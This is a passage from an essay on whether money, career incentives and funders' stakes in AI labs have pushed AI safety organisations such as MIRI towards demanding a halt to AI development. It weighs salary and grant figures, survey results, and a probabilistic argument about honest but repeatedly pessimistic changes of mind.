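Much of that other work has nothing to do with a halt. It includes advising governments on reporting rules, running training courses and studying how countries might cooperate. Governments also began to write laws about AI in those years, so the field would have needed more policy staff even if it wanted only sensible rules. McAleese's figures show a move towards policy, but they cannot show how many of the new people want restriction for its own sake.

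Donors do not seem to give the most money to groups that make radical demands. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. MIRI took in $1.5 million that year. A single year is a poor guide, since one large gift can distort it and MIRI was not fundraising. Still, anyone who wanted to build a well-funded safety organisation in 2024 had better reason to measure AI systems than to demand that companies stop making them.

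Surveys provide little evidence about drift in the safety field, because most of them question a different group of people. The 2023 survey that MIRI's treaty drafters cite questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, most of whom did not work on safety. Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Wanting slower progress is therefore common, though not the majority view, among people whose careers depend on AI research, but it is much milder than wanting a halt.

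Estimates of the safety community's own hopes are less reliable. Teslo's estimate of how many support handing authority to AI was only a personal impression. It also doesn't show how many want superintelligence, since a person can want that and still want people to remain in charge.

Testing the drift claim would require a survey that asks LessWrong readers and effective altruists whether, and on what conditions, AGI should ever be built, when they joined, and who pays them. The claim would be supported if people with salaries from policy groups answered "never" much more often than unpaid members who joined at the same time, though some of the paid members might have taken their jobs because they already held that view.

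### Incentives to keep building

Money also discourages people from calling for a halt. A laboratory can offer its staff shares as well as a salary, and a halt would make those shares worth less. Evan Hubinger, who earned about $150,000 a year at MIRI between 2020 and 2022, now works at Anthropic, as does Karnofsky. Both may have moved because they thought they could do more good inside a laboratory.

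Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned. A colleague who agreed with everything he said would have had a good financial reason to stay until the next shares vested, and by then might have had another grant to wait for. If the incentive-drift argument is sound, it applies at least as strongly to people who stay at the laboratories and conclude that building AI carefully is the best way to make it safe.

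Access also matters, because researchers need a company's permission to test its unreleased models, and policy advisers need officials to keep inviting them. Neither group is likely to gain by demanding that the company close its main business. Michels's Social Democrats became more cautious for similar reasons.

Some of the field's funders have also invested in AI laboratories. Tallinn has given MIRI $1.6 million and led Anthropic's first large investment round. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in the same round. A donor who holds shares in a laboratory stands to lose money if AI development is halted. That makes Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI harder to explain by self-interest, and it may help explain why other donors prefer to fund research that a laboratory could use.

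Funders have also been wary of MIRI in particular. Open Philanthropy said it made a larger grant in 2017 partly because it had by then supported several other groups, so the grant was less likely to look like an "outsized endorsement" of MIRI's approach. That approach was mathematical research, and a funder with this concern would probably be more worried about appearing to endorse a worldwide ban.

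### Accusations of self-interest

By 2011, LessWrong users were arguing about Yudkowsky's salary, then about $80,000. In the comments on *SIAI Fundraising*, an early draft of the review of the Institute's tax filings, some accused him of self-interest. Others replied that staff might be paying for their own health insurance and had to live in one of the most expensive parts of the United States to meet donors and collaborators. The reviewer had expected a salary of about $70,000, noted that a software developer could earn more in private industry, and decided to donate.

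The sums are now much larger. According to ProPublica, Yudkowsky's pay was $188,000 in 2022, $573,000 in 2023 and $600,000 in 2024. It tripled in the year MIRI began aiming for a halt to AI development, and in 2024 it was slightly more than all the contributions MIRI received. MIRI's records contain no stronger evidence of personal incentives.

But the timing of the raise does not fit the accusation well. Yudkowsky announced his despair about alignment in April 2022, while he was on the lower salary. The money also came from reserves that donors had built up in earlier years, not from new supporters of a halt. And MIRI's staff did not have to campaign to be paid that much. In 2021 MIRI paid $600,000 to Edward Kmett, a programmer who worked on technical projects and published them openly. It is unclear from the figures why MIRI raised Yudkowsky's pay, and a high salary gives him a reason to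 keep MIRI going whatever work it does.

Some people have also suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of warning about extinction to sell their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It was a bestseller, but MIRI reports that it spent far more producing and promoting the book than it will ever earn from it.

David Sacks calls the whole network of organisations and funders the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He is right that a few rich donors support many of the groups that call for rules on AI, but the comparison with the arms industry is misleading about the amount of money involved and the incentives. Arms makers earn more when governments buy more weapons, while MIRI would earn nothing from a treaty and might lose its purpose. MIRI also spends only about $7 million a year, which is tiny compared with what AI companies would lose if they had to stop training new models.

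The accusation is more plausible against companies such as Anthropic, since rules can protect an established company from new rivals. Amodei's early interest in the danger shows that he did not invent his worries to help Anthropic, but he might not choose its present proposals if he owned no shares in the company.

### Drift and honest changes of mind

All of MIRI's big changes since 2002, except the one in 2013, have been towards a gloomier view. To a critic, this looks like an organisation that pays attention only to bad news.

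Probability theory partly supports the critic. If people expect evidence to raise their estimate of a danger on average, they should raise it now, so the changes they expect must balance out. Suppose someone puts the danger at 50% and is 90% sure that next year's evidence will move the estimate to 55%. There must then be a 10% chance that it will fall to 5%, because 0.9 × 5 equals 0.1 × 45. Honest people can therefore revise their estimates in the same direction many times in a row, as long as they were open to a large reversal that did not happen. A run of pessimistic changes proves drift only if they ignored good news.

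In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be much more hopeful if he expected a series of gradually worsening accidents, and the misbehaviour that MIRI's treaty drafters now cite could be the beginning of one. By that standard it is mildly good news, but MIRI's demands have become stricter. Yudkowsky could answer that small accidents help only if builders slow down and learn from them, and that the laboratories are still racing. That answer is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he also said what kind of accident, followed by what kind of response, would make him more hopeful.

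Bostrom has not behaved as one would expect if money and careers had shifted his views. When he warned of a permanent ban on AI in 2023, he still ran an institute whose donors cared about existential risk, and the warning did not help him raise money from people who wanted a halt.

The same test applies to the companies, with good and bad news swapped. A laboratory founded to build AI safely should slow down when its safety research goes badly. If it finds a reason to continue after every disappointment, building AI has become an end in itself, as the party did for Michels's officials.

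For groups that want a halt, the clearest sign of drift would be a change in their conditions for lifting it. For example, alignment researchers might build the record of success that MIRI's staff have asked for, and MIRI might then argue that the halt must continue because of unemployment. MIRI might be sincere, since its treaty drafters have allowed for such conditions. But a condition that a group first insists on after the others have been met is much better evidence of drift than one it wrote down at the start.
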